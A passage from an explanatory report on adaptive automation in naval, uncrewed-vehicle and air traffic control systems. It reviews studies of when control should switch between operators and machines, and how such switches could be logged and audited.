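The comparison cannot catch every error. The operator's stored view is what the operator typed, perhaps minutes ago, and may not be what the operator now thinks. Both views also depend on the same sensors. If radar interference produces a false track, as it did for the Patriot batteries in 2003, the operator and the machine may agree on a missile that does not exist. Their agreement would then be falsely reassuring, like the green flags at Machynlleth. Finally, the two views describe the contact, not the allocation, so comparing them won't directly reveal that an operator wrongly believes the machine is identifying a certain group of contacts,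 which is the kind of mistake the Asiana crew made.

### A trigger for one missed contact

De Greef and Arciszewski use two kinds of trigger because an operator can miss a single contact even when not overloaded. The operator may be distracted, may be concentrating too hard on something else, or may have judged the contact unimportant.

In these cases, the trigger is the time left to act, which the system can usually express as a distance. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds, so a rule that someone must act within 50 seconds of impact becomes a circle on the map. One circle is the identification safety range, inside which no contact should remain unidentified. Another marks the distance by which the crew should have engaged a hostile missile. The ship's weapons set further limits, especially their minimum range, inside which they don't work.

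This kind of trigger is easy to audit. The log contains the contact's position, so a reviewer with the list of ranges can check whether the machine was allowed to intervene.

The system can't distinguish an operator who has overlooked a contact from one deliberately holding back, although de Greef and Arciszewski mention both possibilities. The difference hardly matters for identification. But an officer may have good reason to wait before firing at an aircraft that might turn away, and a machine that stepped in at a fixed distance would overrule that decision. The upper bound the user sets beforehand therefore matters most for engagement.

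### Triggers for general overload

When the operator has too much to do overall, the machine should take over the work that contributes least to the operator's understanding of the situation, and give it back when the workload falls. Recognising overload is the hard part. De Greef and Arciszewski looked for signs of it in the work itself rather than in physiological measurements, which had proved difficult to use in this setting.

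Their first candidate was reaction time. The system learns how long an operator normally takes to answer a signal, and treats slower answers as a sign of trouble. They tried this out on recordings of warfare officers from an earlier trial. One officer took 32.9 seconds on average, with a standard error of 3 seconds, so the threshold for extra help was

32.9 + 3 = 35.9 seconds.

In one scenario of about 25 minutes this officer received 21 signals. Seven answers were slower than the normal band and twelve were faster.

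Fewer than one signal a minute provides little information, as de Greef and Arciszewski themselves concluded. The threshold also looks too tight. A standard error measures the precision of an average, not the variation in single responses, so an ordinary slow answer can easily exceed the threshold. A third of this officer's answers exceeded it. If each had changed the allocation, control might have switched back and forth often enough to be a nuisance itself.

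The second measure is the number of disagreements between the two stored views. When operators fall behind, their entries go out of date and disagreements accumulate. This count reflects the whole picture rather than single answers. However, it also rises when contacts are ambiguous, even if the operator is coping well, because the machine is then likely to revise its own view more often.

The third ingredient is an estimate of how demanding the situation is, whatever the operator is doing about it. It comes from a model by Mark Neerincx, another TNO researcher, with three factors:

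- Time occupied is the share of the available time that the work fills. A common rule of thumb is that it should not exceed 70 to 80%. De Greef and Arciszewski estimate it from the number of contacts.
- Task-set switching is the effort of turning from one thing to another. Going from classification to engagement probably costs more than going from one contact to the next within the same task.
- Level of information processing is the difficulty of the thinking involved. Unknown, suspect and hostile contacts count as difficult, the first two because there is little to go on and the last because the crew has to judge what they intend.

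The model lets the system use each contact's course and speed to estimate how many contacts will enter an operator's sector in the next few minutes. The system could then offer help before the operator falls behind.

De Greef and Arciszewski argue for combining all three measures but give no formula or thresholds for doing so. A reviewer can check a critical range against a map, but to check why the machine classified an operator as overloaded, they would need the measurements and the exact rule in force that day, including its weights and the operator's learned averages.

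### Eighteen students and a rising number of contacts

The first experiment tested whether counting contacts is a fair way to estimate workload. Eighteen university students acted as operators at a simplified naval workstation. They had to classify and identify everything within 38 nautical miles of their ship and shoot down anything that dived towards it. Each student worked through three scenarios, in varying order, and rated the workload from 1 to 5 every 100 seconds.

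| Scenario | Contacts | Contacts behaving in a hostile way |
|---|---|---|
| Underload | 9 | 1 |
| Normal | 19 | 7 |
| Overload | 34 | 16 |

The ratings rose with each scenario, and all the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05). A logging failure lost one student's ratings, leaving data from 17 students.

Participants unsurprisingly felt they had more work with almost four times as many contacts. The number of hostile contacts rose along with the total, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, which designers would need to know to build a trigger that combines them. The experiment also did not test any change of allocation. It supports the idea that the system can estimate workload from its own list of tracks, at least for beginners.

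### Eight naval personnel, with and without adaptation

The second experiment was closer to real work. Four warfare officers and four warfare officer assistants, all with several years of operational experience, each worked alone at a console with four touch screens, connected to a simulated ship. They had to build a picture of the surrounding sea and air, defend the ship, steer it and direct a helicopter. There were four scenarios, each lasting about 20 minutes. Two involved conventional warfare at a time of high tension, and two involved smuggling, with the possibility of a terrorist attack.

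*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (De Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx, 2010) compared adaptive operation with fixed operation. It reports that adaptation clearly improved performance, with efficiency gains of 60% overall and 65% in the more complicated "asymmetrical" scenarios. Participants' ratings of workload and trust stayed the same, and the study found no negative side effects.

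Every second, the system logged:

- the number of contacts and the number of signals;
- how many contacts the operator had dealt with, and the reaction times to signals;
- both stored views, including the position, class and identity of each contact.

The participants also rated their workload every 80 seconds. The analysts counted a missed rating as 5, the highest. This is a reasonable guess about a busy operator, but it may be wrong.

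De Greef and Arciszewski used the runs without adaptation to check whether their measures tracked the difficulty of the work. In the smuggling scenarios, which had a larger share of ambiguous contacts, more contacts were waiting for a first identification, operators answered identification signals more slowly, and there were more disagreements between the two views. Yet the participants did not rate these scenarios as more work.

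This seems to be because people protected themselves by doing less. They concentrated on a smaller area around the ship and accepted the risk of leaving distant contacts unidentified. One participant admitted that the rating should have been 5 much of the time because the work wasn't getting done. An operator in this state would not ask for help, and a trigger based on how busy people felt would not provide it. The disagreement count did register the difference, which is the study's best evidence for keeping two views.

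Rank also mattered, as officers let more signals accumulate than assistants did, mainly in the smuggling scenarios. The Navy trains assistants to complete the picture and officers to deal with possible threats. A backlog that indicates overload in an assistant may therefore be a sensible choice of priorities in an officer, so a single threshold would be wrong for one of them.

Eight participants are too few to support firm conclusions. The statistical tests apparently treat successive slices of a run as independent observations, although slices from the same person are not, so the results look firmer than they are. All eight worked alone, whereas on a ship the officer and the assistant would divide the contacts between them. Twenty-minute runs cannot show what happens over an eight-hour watch, when the operator may have stopped looking at contacts assigned to the machine. Finding no side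 effects among eight people is also very weak evidence against rare ones, such as the machine misidentifying a contact and nobody challenging it.

### Eight named levels for uncrewed boats

TNO has continued this line of work with uncrewed boats. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, September 2026) presents a scale of eight levels of automation, adapted from one that NASA researchers drew up in 2003 for spacecraft. Neerincx is a co-author. The paper names each level, because people learn little from a number alone, and states how closely the person must stay involved.

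| Level | Name | Division of work | Person's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | The person does everything | "Is the loop" |
| 2 | Operated | The person does every step, with the machine as a tool | In the loop |
| 3 | Informed | The person creates and assigns tasks, and the machine carries them out under close supervision | In the loop |
| 4 | Task delegation | The machine proposes tasks and the person selects one; if the person does not choose in time, the machine goes ahead with its own proposal | In the loop |
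| 5 | Play delegation | The machine selects a prepared plan, and the person has a limited time to veto it | On the loop |
| 6 | Goal delegation | The person sets goals; the machine creates tasks and starts the best one, and the person can intervene only after that | On the loop |
| 7 | Mission delegation with veto | As level 6, but the person sets only a mission goal and hears from the machine only if the mission requires it | On the loop |
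| 8 | Mission delegation | The person sets a mission goal and has no further contact | Out of the loop |

Van Tuijn and colleagues use the scale to write team design patterns, reusable descriptions of how people and machines share a certain kind of work, with the advantages and risks of each arrangement. They wrote one pattern for level 4 and one for level 6, built an interface for each, and showed both to two experts in naval operations. The scenario began with little urgency and ended with an acute threat. The experts did not prefer either level for the whole scenario.

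The researchers then mixed the two levels within a single decision, using a four-step model of decision-making: observe, orient, decide, act. The machine gathers and filters sensor data and offers a first interpretation, mostly at level 6. At level 4, it ranks the possible actions, and the person can add others or overrule the ranking. The machine carries out routine manoeuvres automatically, such as keeping the boats out of each other's way, but it waits for the person before taking any action that could endanger people or escalate a conflict.

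Two more experts assessed this version and also preferred different levels of automation at different steps. This result fits the older advice to automate information gathering more than decisions, but it comes from the opinions of four people who looked at prototypes. Van Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully evaluated the pattern's claimed benefits, and list mode confusion among its disadvantages.

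The most interesting proposal is to lock certain critical tasks to human approval for the whole mission. Before the mission, planners would set each kind of action to either human-approved or autonomous execution, and the team could later switch some of the settings that weren't locked. Neither a person in a hurry nor an overload trigger could then hand a locked decision to the machine. The lock makes the allocation less adjustable, which would do the most harm where an attack arrives faster than a person can respond, the problem that led Patriot's crews to use automatic mode.

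The lock guarantees a human decision only if "human-approved" requires one, and the proposal's definition does not. Its description of the interface allows the machine to act after explicit approval or when a visible countdown runs out, so an operator looking at another screen could "approve" an attack by doing nothing. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, waiting for approval is level 5 and acting after a countdown is level 6. To guarantee a human decision, designers would have to remove the countdown for locked tasks. Whether or not they do, the log should record whether a person pressed the button or the time expired.

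### Do levels predict how operators will perform?

Many researchers also hoped that designers could use a system's level of automation to predict how well its operators would perform, how hard they would have to work and how aware they would be of what was going on.

The best-known prediction is the lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but make things worse when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) base this claim on their earlier combined analysis of 18 studies, which found this pattern.

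Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of the Halden reactor project in Norway, doubt that the pattern extends to real control rooms. They made this criticism in 2018 in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, a reply to David Kaber, who had helped Mica Endsley develop an earlier set of levels. Kaber had admitted that experiments on levels gave inconsistent results but wanted to refine the levels rather than abandon them. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 studies had used anyone other than students. Ten of the twelve correlations reported for those four were zero.

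A zero in that analysis means that a study found no statistically significant difference, either because there is no effect or because the study was too small to detect one. The four studies therefore neither support nor refute the prediction.

Jamieson and Skraaning also had evidence of their own. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, goes back over four experiments in simulated nuclear control rooms:

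- In a 1998 study, three experts had sorted six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting by counting and timing what the automatic devices and the operators did. Depending on the formula, almost any classification was possible.
- In a 2002 study on a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient. The level had no effect on workload, awareness or the handling of failures. Most participants were engineers working alone, not licensed operators in crews.
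- In a second study that year, licensed crews in Norway followed procedures with four degrees of automation. Their awareness of the situation rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction.
- In 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The analysts searched for moments when operators had lost track of events and examined 17 probable cases. They did not find the loss of performance they had expected.

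The Norwegian experiment with licensed crews became the main point of contention when Jamieson and Skraaning published it as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Wickens and colleagues replied that it did not properly test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation fails. In this experiment a valve in the plant failed while the computerised procedures kept working, and help with procedures might well make a stuck valve easier to deal with. The experimenters measured awareness by asking operators how important various readings were, not what the readings currently showed. The experiment had only eight crews in each condition and no measure of routine performance. The operators' own ratings did fit the prediction.

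The objection about the valve seems the strongest, because it means the experiment left out the event the theory is about. But the prediction still has very little support from studies of professionals doing realistic work, and Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open.

Practitioners have had trouble with levels as well. Jamieson and Skraaning cite an FAA working group's finding that several airlines' policies at first ranked cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy, but the airlines later dropped the ranking. Pilots select the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle separately, in many combinations that do not fall into a single order. The Asiana crew had the autopilot off, one flight director on and the autothrottle in HOLD, which is hard to assign to a single level. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a software architect asked whether anyone in the audience found levels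 useful for designing automation, and nobody did.

According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber held that levels are handy and that researchers should keep them until they have something better. They answered that a model that predicts badly isn't handy, and that keeping it discourages people from looking for a replacement. Kaber gave levels a more modest role in a later talk, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019). Designers would use them at the start to sketch possible divisions of work. For detailed design, they would need levels with data on how people had performed under each one in existing systems. They would use other methods for testing and operation.

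This is a sensible retreat, but it depends on data that may never exist. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 1985 warning that nobody would collect enough human performance data to make such predictions work. More than thirty years later, they thought the warning had proved correct.

### A level as a record of authority

We can also use a level to record a fact about the past. "At 14:10:05 the identification of this contact was at VETO" means that the identity assigned by the machine was in force and the operator could reverse it. Whether VETO makes operators less attentive has no bearing on whether that record is true. Mary Cummings also replied to Kaber and, by his summary, saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems, but classification is what we need for a log.

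In the 1998 scenarios, three experts tried to sum up interlocks, controllers, protection systems and manual work in one label, and they disagreed with a set of formulas on how automated a scenario was. A level assigned afterwards in this way is an opinion and makes poor evidence. In the Dutch design, the level is a setting for one task and one contact, and the software follows it, so nobody has to estimate it. A level seems fit for the record only when it is a setting of this kind.

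The record should also define each level it names. "Level 4" on Sheridan and Verplank's scale means the machine makes a recommendation and the person acts. On van Tuijn and colleagues' scale, it means the machine acts on its own proposal if the person does not choose in time. An investigator who used the wrong scale would reach the wrong conclusion about whether a person or the machine launched a weapon.

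Even a well-defined level describes only how work is divided at one moment. Kaber paraphrases Neelam Naikar, another contributor to the 2018 exchange, as distinguishing "who does what" from "who can do what". To judge whether a change in that division was legitimate, a reviewer also needs to know who could do what, which in the Dutch design means knowing the bounds that the user set beforehand.

De Greef and Arciszewski's published list of data for their trial with naval personnel omits both the level of automation in force and the bounds. This didn't matter for the runs they analysed, because the allocation never changed. In an adaptive run, a reviewer with only that list could see the operator's and the machine's information on a contact at every second, but not which the ship was acting on.

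## Plays and working agreements: delegating to teams of uncrewed vehicles

The Dutch naval design sets a level of automation for each task and each contact. An operator with several uncrewed vehicles can also hand over a whole job, as a manager does with staff. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller proposes doing this with plays, an idea from team sports. A play is a named plan that the operator and the automation both know in advance. The operator calls the play, adds any instructions that seem necessary and leaves the rest to the automation. Miller, of the US company Smart Information Flow Technologies, developed the approach with others, including Raja Parasuraman, one of the researchers behind the four stages of automation.

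The glossary in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) places playbooks between programming every detail of a task and stating only a high-level goal. In practice, a play can be close to either extreme, depending on how much detail the operator adds.

### What the operator orders and what the automation owes

Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction, each of which gives the automation a different duty.

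| The operator gives | The automation must |
|---|---|
| A goal | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| A plan | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
| Actions or states to avoid | Avoid them if possible, and report if not |
| Actions or states to include | Include them if possible, and report if not |
| Priorities among outcomes | Choose the actions that score best against them |

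The difference between a goal and a plan matters most when something goes wrong. If an aircraft flies its assigned search and misses a smuggler's boat, it has carried out a plan to search the bay but failed at a goal of finding the boat. If the only log entry is "bay search", an investigator could not tell whether the operator had ordered the plan or the goal.

A prototype that Miller's company developed with Honeywell Laboratories let a mission leader plan attacks by uncrewed combat aircraft. The leader might choose the play "Airfield Denial", which the software defines as flying in, attacking and flying out. The leader must then supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. After that, the leader can press "Finish Plan" at any time, and a planning program fills in the rest or reports that no workable plan exists, for instance because the aircraft don't have enough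 fuel to reach the target. As few as five selections could produce a plan for several aircraft.

A leader who wants more control can open any part of the play. In the inbound flight, for example, the leader can choose between flying in formation and flying dispersed, and can continue down to single manoeuvres. The prototype was meant only for planning before a mission, and users could not yet define new top-level plays.

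### One surveillance job at three depths

Suppose an operator has three aircraft and wants one to watch a harbour mouth. A1 and A2 carry thermal cameras, and A3 has an ordinary one. The play "Watch area" allows any aircraft to take any of four routes and fly either of two search patterns, so there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible plans. Each instruction the operator adds removes some of them.

| Depth | Instruction | Plans left | What the operator can read | What the operator can change |
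|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | Watch the harbour mouth | 24 | The play, the area and the plan the automation picked | The play or the area; any other detail, by adding an instruction |
| Constrain | Also use a thermal camera and stay clear of the hospital, which rules out one route | 12 | The same, plus the two limits | The same, plus either limit |
| Specify | Also use A2, the north route and the circling pattern | 1 | Every detail, all of it fixed by the operator | Any detail, by choosing a new one or leaving it to the automation |

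The number of plans left is a rough measure of the automation's discretion, and it determines what happens when conditions change. Suppose A2 has to land with engine trouble. If the operator only called the play, 16 plans remain and the automation can send either of the other aircraft. Under the two constraints, six plans remain, all using A1. If the operator specified everything, no plan remains, so the automation must report the problem and nobody watches the harbour until the operator responds. Detailed instructions give the operator more control at the start but may require the operator's attention later, possibly at a bad moment.

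The finished plan (A2, north route, circling) could look the same at all three depths. To make the allocation inspectable, the display has to mark which details the operator fixed and which the automation chose, because the automation may change only its own choices. The log needs the same distinction, which it can make by storing the operator's instructions separately from the finished plan. A reviewer can then compare the two and see who chose the route.

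A finished plan is also a recommendation, and people tend to accept recommendations too easily. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment in which participants decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy. Some received only information about the possible pairings. Others received advice that was right either 80% or 60% of the time, given as a ranked list, the best three options, or a single best choice.

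Correct recommendations improved decisions more than information alone, and recommending a single best choice helped most. When the recommendations were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds, but not with information alone. The drop was larger with the more reliable aid, presumably because participants had learned to trust it. The experiment did not involve plays, but it suggests that an operator who calls a play with few instructions should see the facts behind the finished plan. A ranked list of other plans may not be enough, since participants given a ranked list also became much less accurate when the recommendations were wrong.

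### Working agreements

A play covers one job, but other tasks will come up while the vehicles are doing it. A working agreement, made before the mission, specifies which party will perform each kind of task and under which conditions. The limits that users set in the Dutch naval design are one form of working agreement. Air traffic control centres have similar letters of agreement with their neighbours.

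US Navy researchers built working agreements into IMPACT, a prototype in which one operator directs teams of uncrewed vehicles by calling plays. Its task manager shows one queue of tasks for the operator and another for the automation. For example, if the software predicts that an aircraft will enter a closed area, the task manager creates a rerouting task. The automation performs the task immediately if the agreement allows it to; otherwise, the operator decides. The operator can also reassign tasks by hand, or take direct control regardless of the agreement.

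An agreement for the harbour mission might look like this:

| Task | Condition | Performed by |
|---|---|---|
| Reroute an aircraft around a closed area | The harbour mouth stays in view | Automation |
| Reroute an aircraft around a closed area | The harbour mouth would go out of view | Operator |
| Replace an aircraft that has to land | Another thermal camera is available | Automation |
| Descend to identify a boat | Always | Operator |

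A play is easier to inspect than an agreement because it has a name, a few vehicles and a plan that the operator can see on a map. To learn from the agreement who would reroute A2 right now, the operator has to find the right row and then work out whether the harbour would stay in view. A good display would work this out for the operator and show the current holder of each task next to the rule. IMPACT's two queues show who holds a task, but only once the task exists.

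Even the details of existing tasks can be hard to find. An evaluation of one task manager for uncrewed vehicles found that operators had to open each task to see important information about it. The designers then changed how the display presented that information.

Plays and working agreements also need different records. For a play, the log can store a single event that includes who called it, when, with what instructions, and what plan resulted. The caller matters because "play" has more than one meaning. In Miller's system, the operator chooses the play, but at the level van Tuijn and colleagues call "play delegation", the machine chooses and the person has a limited time to object.

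The log needs to include a dated copy of every version of the working agreement, as with the policy in the leaking pipe example, and identify the rule that assigned each task. IMPACT's developers added a service that monitors messages between the system's components and records which person or program initiated each mission and route change. This record can show that the automation rerouted an aircraft, but not whether the agreement allowed it to.

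Plays and working agreements can conflict. Suppose the operator specifies the north route in a play at 14:00, and at 14:20 a newly closed area blocks it. The play requires the north route, but the agreement lets the automation reroute. In IMPACT, a direct command overrides the agreement, but it isn't obvious that an instruction given twenty minutes earlier should still count as a direct command. Designers need to settle this in advance. Otherwise the operator and the automation may each wait for the other to act, and an investigator will have no rule for deciding which of them should have acted.

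### Should the operator or the machine make the switch?

One reason to leave the choice to operators is responsibility. Miller argues that a supervisor who delegates work is still responsible for the result, and so must keep authority that matches that responsibility. Another reason is predictability. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cite a 1994 warning by Charles Billings and David Woods that users may be unable to predict a system that adapts by itself. An operator who has just switched on the automation at least knows that it is on. Skilled operators may also refuse to let a computer decide when they can use their skills.

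The main objection, from Rouse, is that the operator who most needs help is the least able to ask for it. In 1988 Earl Wiener called automation "clumsy" when it adds work at the busiest times. For example, pilots may have to reprogram the flight computer in the last minutes of a descent because air traffic control has changed the runway. A play that needs only a few selections reduces this added work but doesn't eliminate it.

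Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo treat this as a trade-off between the unpredictability of letting the machine choose and the added work of letting the operator choose. They report an experiment in which each participant supervised an uncrewed aircraft and an uncrewed ground vehicle on a simulated reconnaissance mission. Participants had to identify targets the aircraft found, reroute the ground vehicle when an obstacle blocked it, answer radio messages, and notice when icons changed on a map of the area. The researchers used the map task to measure awareness throughout the mission.

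The experiment had three conditions:

- Manual: participants identified every target themselves.
- Static: software took over target identification at a fixed point in the mission.
- Adaptive: the software took over only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map.

Before the software could take over, the three conditions did not differ significantly. Afterwards, participants noticed more changes in both automated conditions than in the manual one, and most in the adaptive condition. Answers to questions about enemy threats followed the same pattern. Participants also rated their workload lower in both automated conditions than in the manual one.

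This is good evidence that help triggered by a person's performance can work better than help on a fixed schedule. It does not show that the machine should trigger the help, because participants could not switch on the software themselves in any condition.

It is also unclear whether help works better when it is timed to performance. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, considered whether such benefits come from the change itself, which might renew people's attention. In one group, the level of automation changed with the participant's performance, and in the other it changed as time passed. The groups' performance did not differ significantly. The trigger may still matter, because a small study can miss a real difference and the performance-based group also had significantly more changes. Ruff and colleagues recommended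 a follow-up with matched pairs, in which one member's performance would trigger the changes and the other would receive the same changes at the same times. This would separate the effect of well-timed help from the effect of change itself.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cite preliminary evidence that delegation by the operator helps in supervising several vehicles. They caution that researchers still had to find out whether the benefits would hold under high workload and stress, the conditions to which the objection applies. The results so far support varying the automation during a mission more clearly than they support giving either the operator or the automation control over when it changes.

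Machine triggers have practical problems too. Performance measures can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to detect a problem, and tasks added only to measure the operator add to the workload. Physiological measures could be faster, but in 2007 nobody had reliably shown that they would work in rough field conditions.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend letting operators set the conditions for automation before a mission. During the mission, at least at first, the system should either ask permission before it takes over a task or announce that it will do so unless the operator objects. They make an exception for emergencies, when certain safety responses could start without permission. They say both methods leave decision authority with the operator, but a busy operator can miss an announcement as easily as they can miss the countdown proposed for uncrewed boats.

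A working agreement partly resolves the dilemma. The operator sets a rule in advance, when there is time to think, and the machine follows it to make the switch when time is short. But the operator still has to foresee the situation, so the agreement only moves that work earlier. Some unpredictability also remains, because an operator who has forgotten the rule may be just as surprised by the switch as one who never had a say in it.

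The usual labels, adaptable and adaptive, don't fit this arrangement well. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo would call it adaptable because the operator defines the conditions, but by the narrower definition each switch is adaptive because the machine makes it. Designers can avoid choosing between the labels by logging both who wrote the rule and who or what applied it.

### Choosing how much of the reasoning to see

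Systems could also let operators adjust what the automation shows them. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested whether people use automated advice more accurately when they choose how much of the reasoning behind it to see. They found no reliable evidence that having this choice improved accuracy.

Participants picked the better of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Rain and other conditions along the way could change these figures. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 80% of the time. A short explanation showed only how important the program considered each of the three factors. A full explanation also showed which vehicle the program rated better on each factor and how it had calculated the scores, so a careful reader could see, for example, that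 it had overlooked the rain. Each participant completed 50 missions with the short explanation, 50 with the full one and 50 with a choice between them.

The first experiment, with 73 students, mixed missions with short and full explanations in one block. The second, with 88 students, put the two types in separate blocks, as in the team's earlier studies.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
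| Missions on which choosers selected the full explanation | 39% | 43% |
| Participants who never selected it | 12 of 73 | 21 of 88 |
| Accepting correct advice, choice compared with short explanation | Better (d = 0.35) | Better (d = 0.25) |
| Rejecting wrong advice | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Overall ability to tell right advice from wrong | No significant difference | No significant difference |

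Here d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In the first experiment, participants accepted 88% of the correct recommendations with the short explanation, 92% with the full one and 91% when they could choose. They also became more inclined to agree with the program in general, so part of the gain probably came from accepting more advice of any kind. Having a choice did not lead to significantly better results than always seeing the full explanation in either experiment.

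In the first experiment, people sensibly selected the full explanation for missions they had rated as harder (5.5 out of 10 on average, against 3.9 for the others). But they did not select it significantly more often for missions marked as high-risk, even though a mistake on those cost them more of their bonus. The block where they could choose the explanation also felt like more work in the first experiment, but not in the second.

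The test of whether people can catch bad advice was fairly weak, because each participant saw only about ten wrong recommendations per condition. The participants were also students who were still improving at the task, and experts might use the choice better. The results also cannot show whether the full explanation helped on the missions for which people selected it, because those missions were probably harder.

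Tatasciore and colleagues combined these results with four of their earlier experiments and found that always showing the full explanation did improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. People accepted correct advice more often but were no better at rejecting wrong advice. They also made decisions faster and had a lower workload. These results give designers little reason to hide the full explanation behind a button unless it clutters the screen or takes time to load, neither of which was a problem in these experiments.

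It would still be worth logging whether the full explanation was on the screen when the operator decided. As with the Asiana crew's annunciator, though, the log would not show whether anyone had read it.

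## Air traffic control: support switched on by a measure of brain activity

A working agreement lets an operator decide in advance when automation should step in, but the operator has to foresee the situation. Air traffic researchers have tried using a measurement of the controller's brain activity as the trigger instead, which doesn't require foresight. Controllers keep the aircraft in one block of airspace, called a sector, safely apart and pass each aircraft on to the next sector. Their workload can change greatly within minutes.

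Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, built a trigger based on brain activity into a realistic simulator at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. When a controller's brain signals suggested overload, the radar screen changed to make the work easier. Brain signals can be measured continuously, even when someone is only watching, and without giving them an extra task. Triggers based on task data, like those in the Dutch naval design, have to wait for a measurable event, such as a slow answer.

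### From the scalp to the radar screen

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages on the scalp. The system turned them into a change on the screen in five steps:

1. Signals: nine electrodes recorded voltages 256 times a second. Software removed the effect of blinks, cut the recording into overlapping two-second pieces and discarded any that movement or speech had distorted.
2. Classifier: the software measured the strength of theta waves at the front of the head, which usually grow stronger as a task gets harder, and of alpha waves further back, which usually weaken. Each controller had first handled three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard traffic. An algorithm chose the measurements that best distinguished the two and gave each a weight.
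3. Index: the software multiplied each measurement by its weight, added the results and a constant, and averaged this score over the last 30 seconds.
4. Threshold: each controller had a personal threshold, which averaged 0.48. The researchers chose it to catch as much of the hard traffic as possible with few false alarms from the easy traffic.
5. Change of support: above the threshold, four aids came on together. Below it, they went off.

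The aids affected only what the screen showed, and the controller still made every decision:

- The screen showed only critical alerts.
- The label of an aircraft calling on the radio stayed blue until the controller moved the mouse over it.
- A shrinking box, instead of a blinking colour, drew attention to a possible collision.
- Aircraft that would not enter the sector disappeared.

Even this short list has an entry that a reviewer could find unclear. For alerts under low workload, the published description lists "No alarms". This presumably means that the software filtered nothing out, but it literally means that the controller received no alarms at all.

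### Twelve trainees, with and without the aids

Twelve students near the end of their three-year controller training each worked through two comparable scenarios, with five minutes of easy traffic, a five-minute transition and five minutes of hard traffic. In one scenario, the system could switch on the aids based on the index. In the other, it calculated the index but did not change the screen. In the table, p is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.

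| Comparison | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| How often the aids came on, hard against easy traffic | More often in hard traffic | 0.04 |
| Index without aids, hard against easy traffic | Higher in hard traffic | 0.03 |
| Index with aids, hard against easy traffic | No significant difference | 0.65 |
| Index in hard traffic, with against without aids | Lower with aids | 0.04 |
| Index in easy traffic, with against without aids | No significant difference | 0.95 |
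| Reaction times, with against without aids | Shorter with aids | 0.045 |
| Students' own workload ratings, with against without aids | No significant difference | 0.068 |

The system did roughly what its designers wanted, but the evidence that it helped is weak. The index was both the trigger and the main measure of success, and a less cluttered screen might change brain signals without making the job any easier. The students' ratings offered an independent check, and Aricò and colleagues cite them as confirmation, but the difference was not significant. Each rating covered a whole scenario, including the easy part, which may have hidden a real effect. The reaction times are also independent of the index, but they measure how quickly students used menus, adjusted for the number of aircraft, and not whether the aircraft stayed apart. The study had twelve participants and several p-values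 just below 0.05, so a repeat could easily turn out differently.

The study also compared some support with none. It therefore can't show that brain signals are a better trigger than the number of aircraft in the sector, which would have switched on the aids in the hard traffic too. It also can't show that switching the aids on and off was better than leaving them on throughout. For uncrewed aircraft, Ruff and colleagues proposed matched pairs in which one person's measurements determine when both people get help. That design would at least separate the effect of timing from the effect of help.

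### A switch that is easy to log and hard to explain

The system has only two states, so its log could be very short. An entry such as "10:42:12, index 0.49, threshold 0.48, aids on" would let a reviewer confirm that the switch followed the rule. To check whether the index was right, the reviewer would have to examine the measurements and calculations behind it. The table below assumes that the controller had only the features Aricò and colleagues describe, which include neither a display of the index nor a button for refusing a change.

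| Step | What the controller could see | What the controller could refuse | What a reviewer would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | The electrode cap | Taking part in the experiment | Raw signals, and which pieces the software discarded |
| Classifier | Nothing | Nothing | Software version, chosen measurements, weights and calibration recordings |
| Index | Nothing | Nothing | Its value over time, and the length of the average |
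| Threshold | Nothing | Nothing | The personal value in force, and how the researchers set it |
| Change of support | The altered screen | Nothing | The time, the resulting state, and which aircraft and alerts the screen left out |

The controller could therefore inspect the result but not the rule, and could not adjust either. Even the result was only partly visible, because an empty corner of the screen could mean that no aircraft were there or that the software had hidden them.

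Keeping the raw signals means storing about 8.3 million numbers per controller per hour. With these and the exact classifier, a reviewer could recalculate the index and might find that stronger theta waves at one electrode had pushed it over the threshold. That would still not explain why the waves were stronger. The classifier had learned to distinguish hard traffic from easy traffic, not to detect overload, and a controller who is coping well with hard traffic may produce similar signals to one who is about to make a mistake. On the calibration recordings, it was right 75% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. Averaging over 30 seconds should remove some of these errors, but not a consistent bias.

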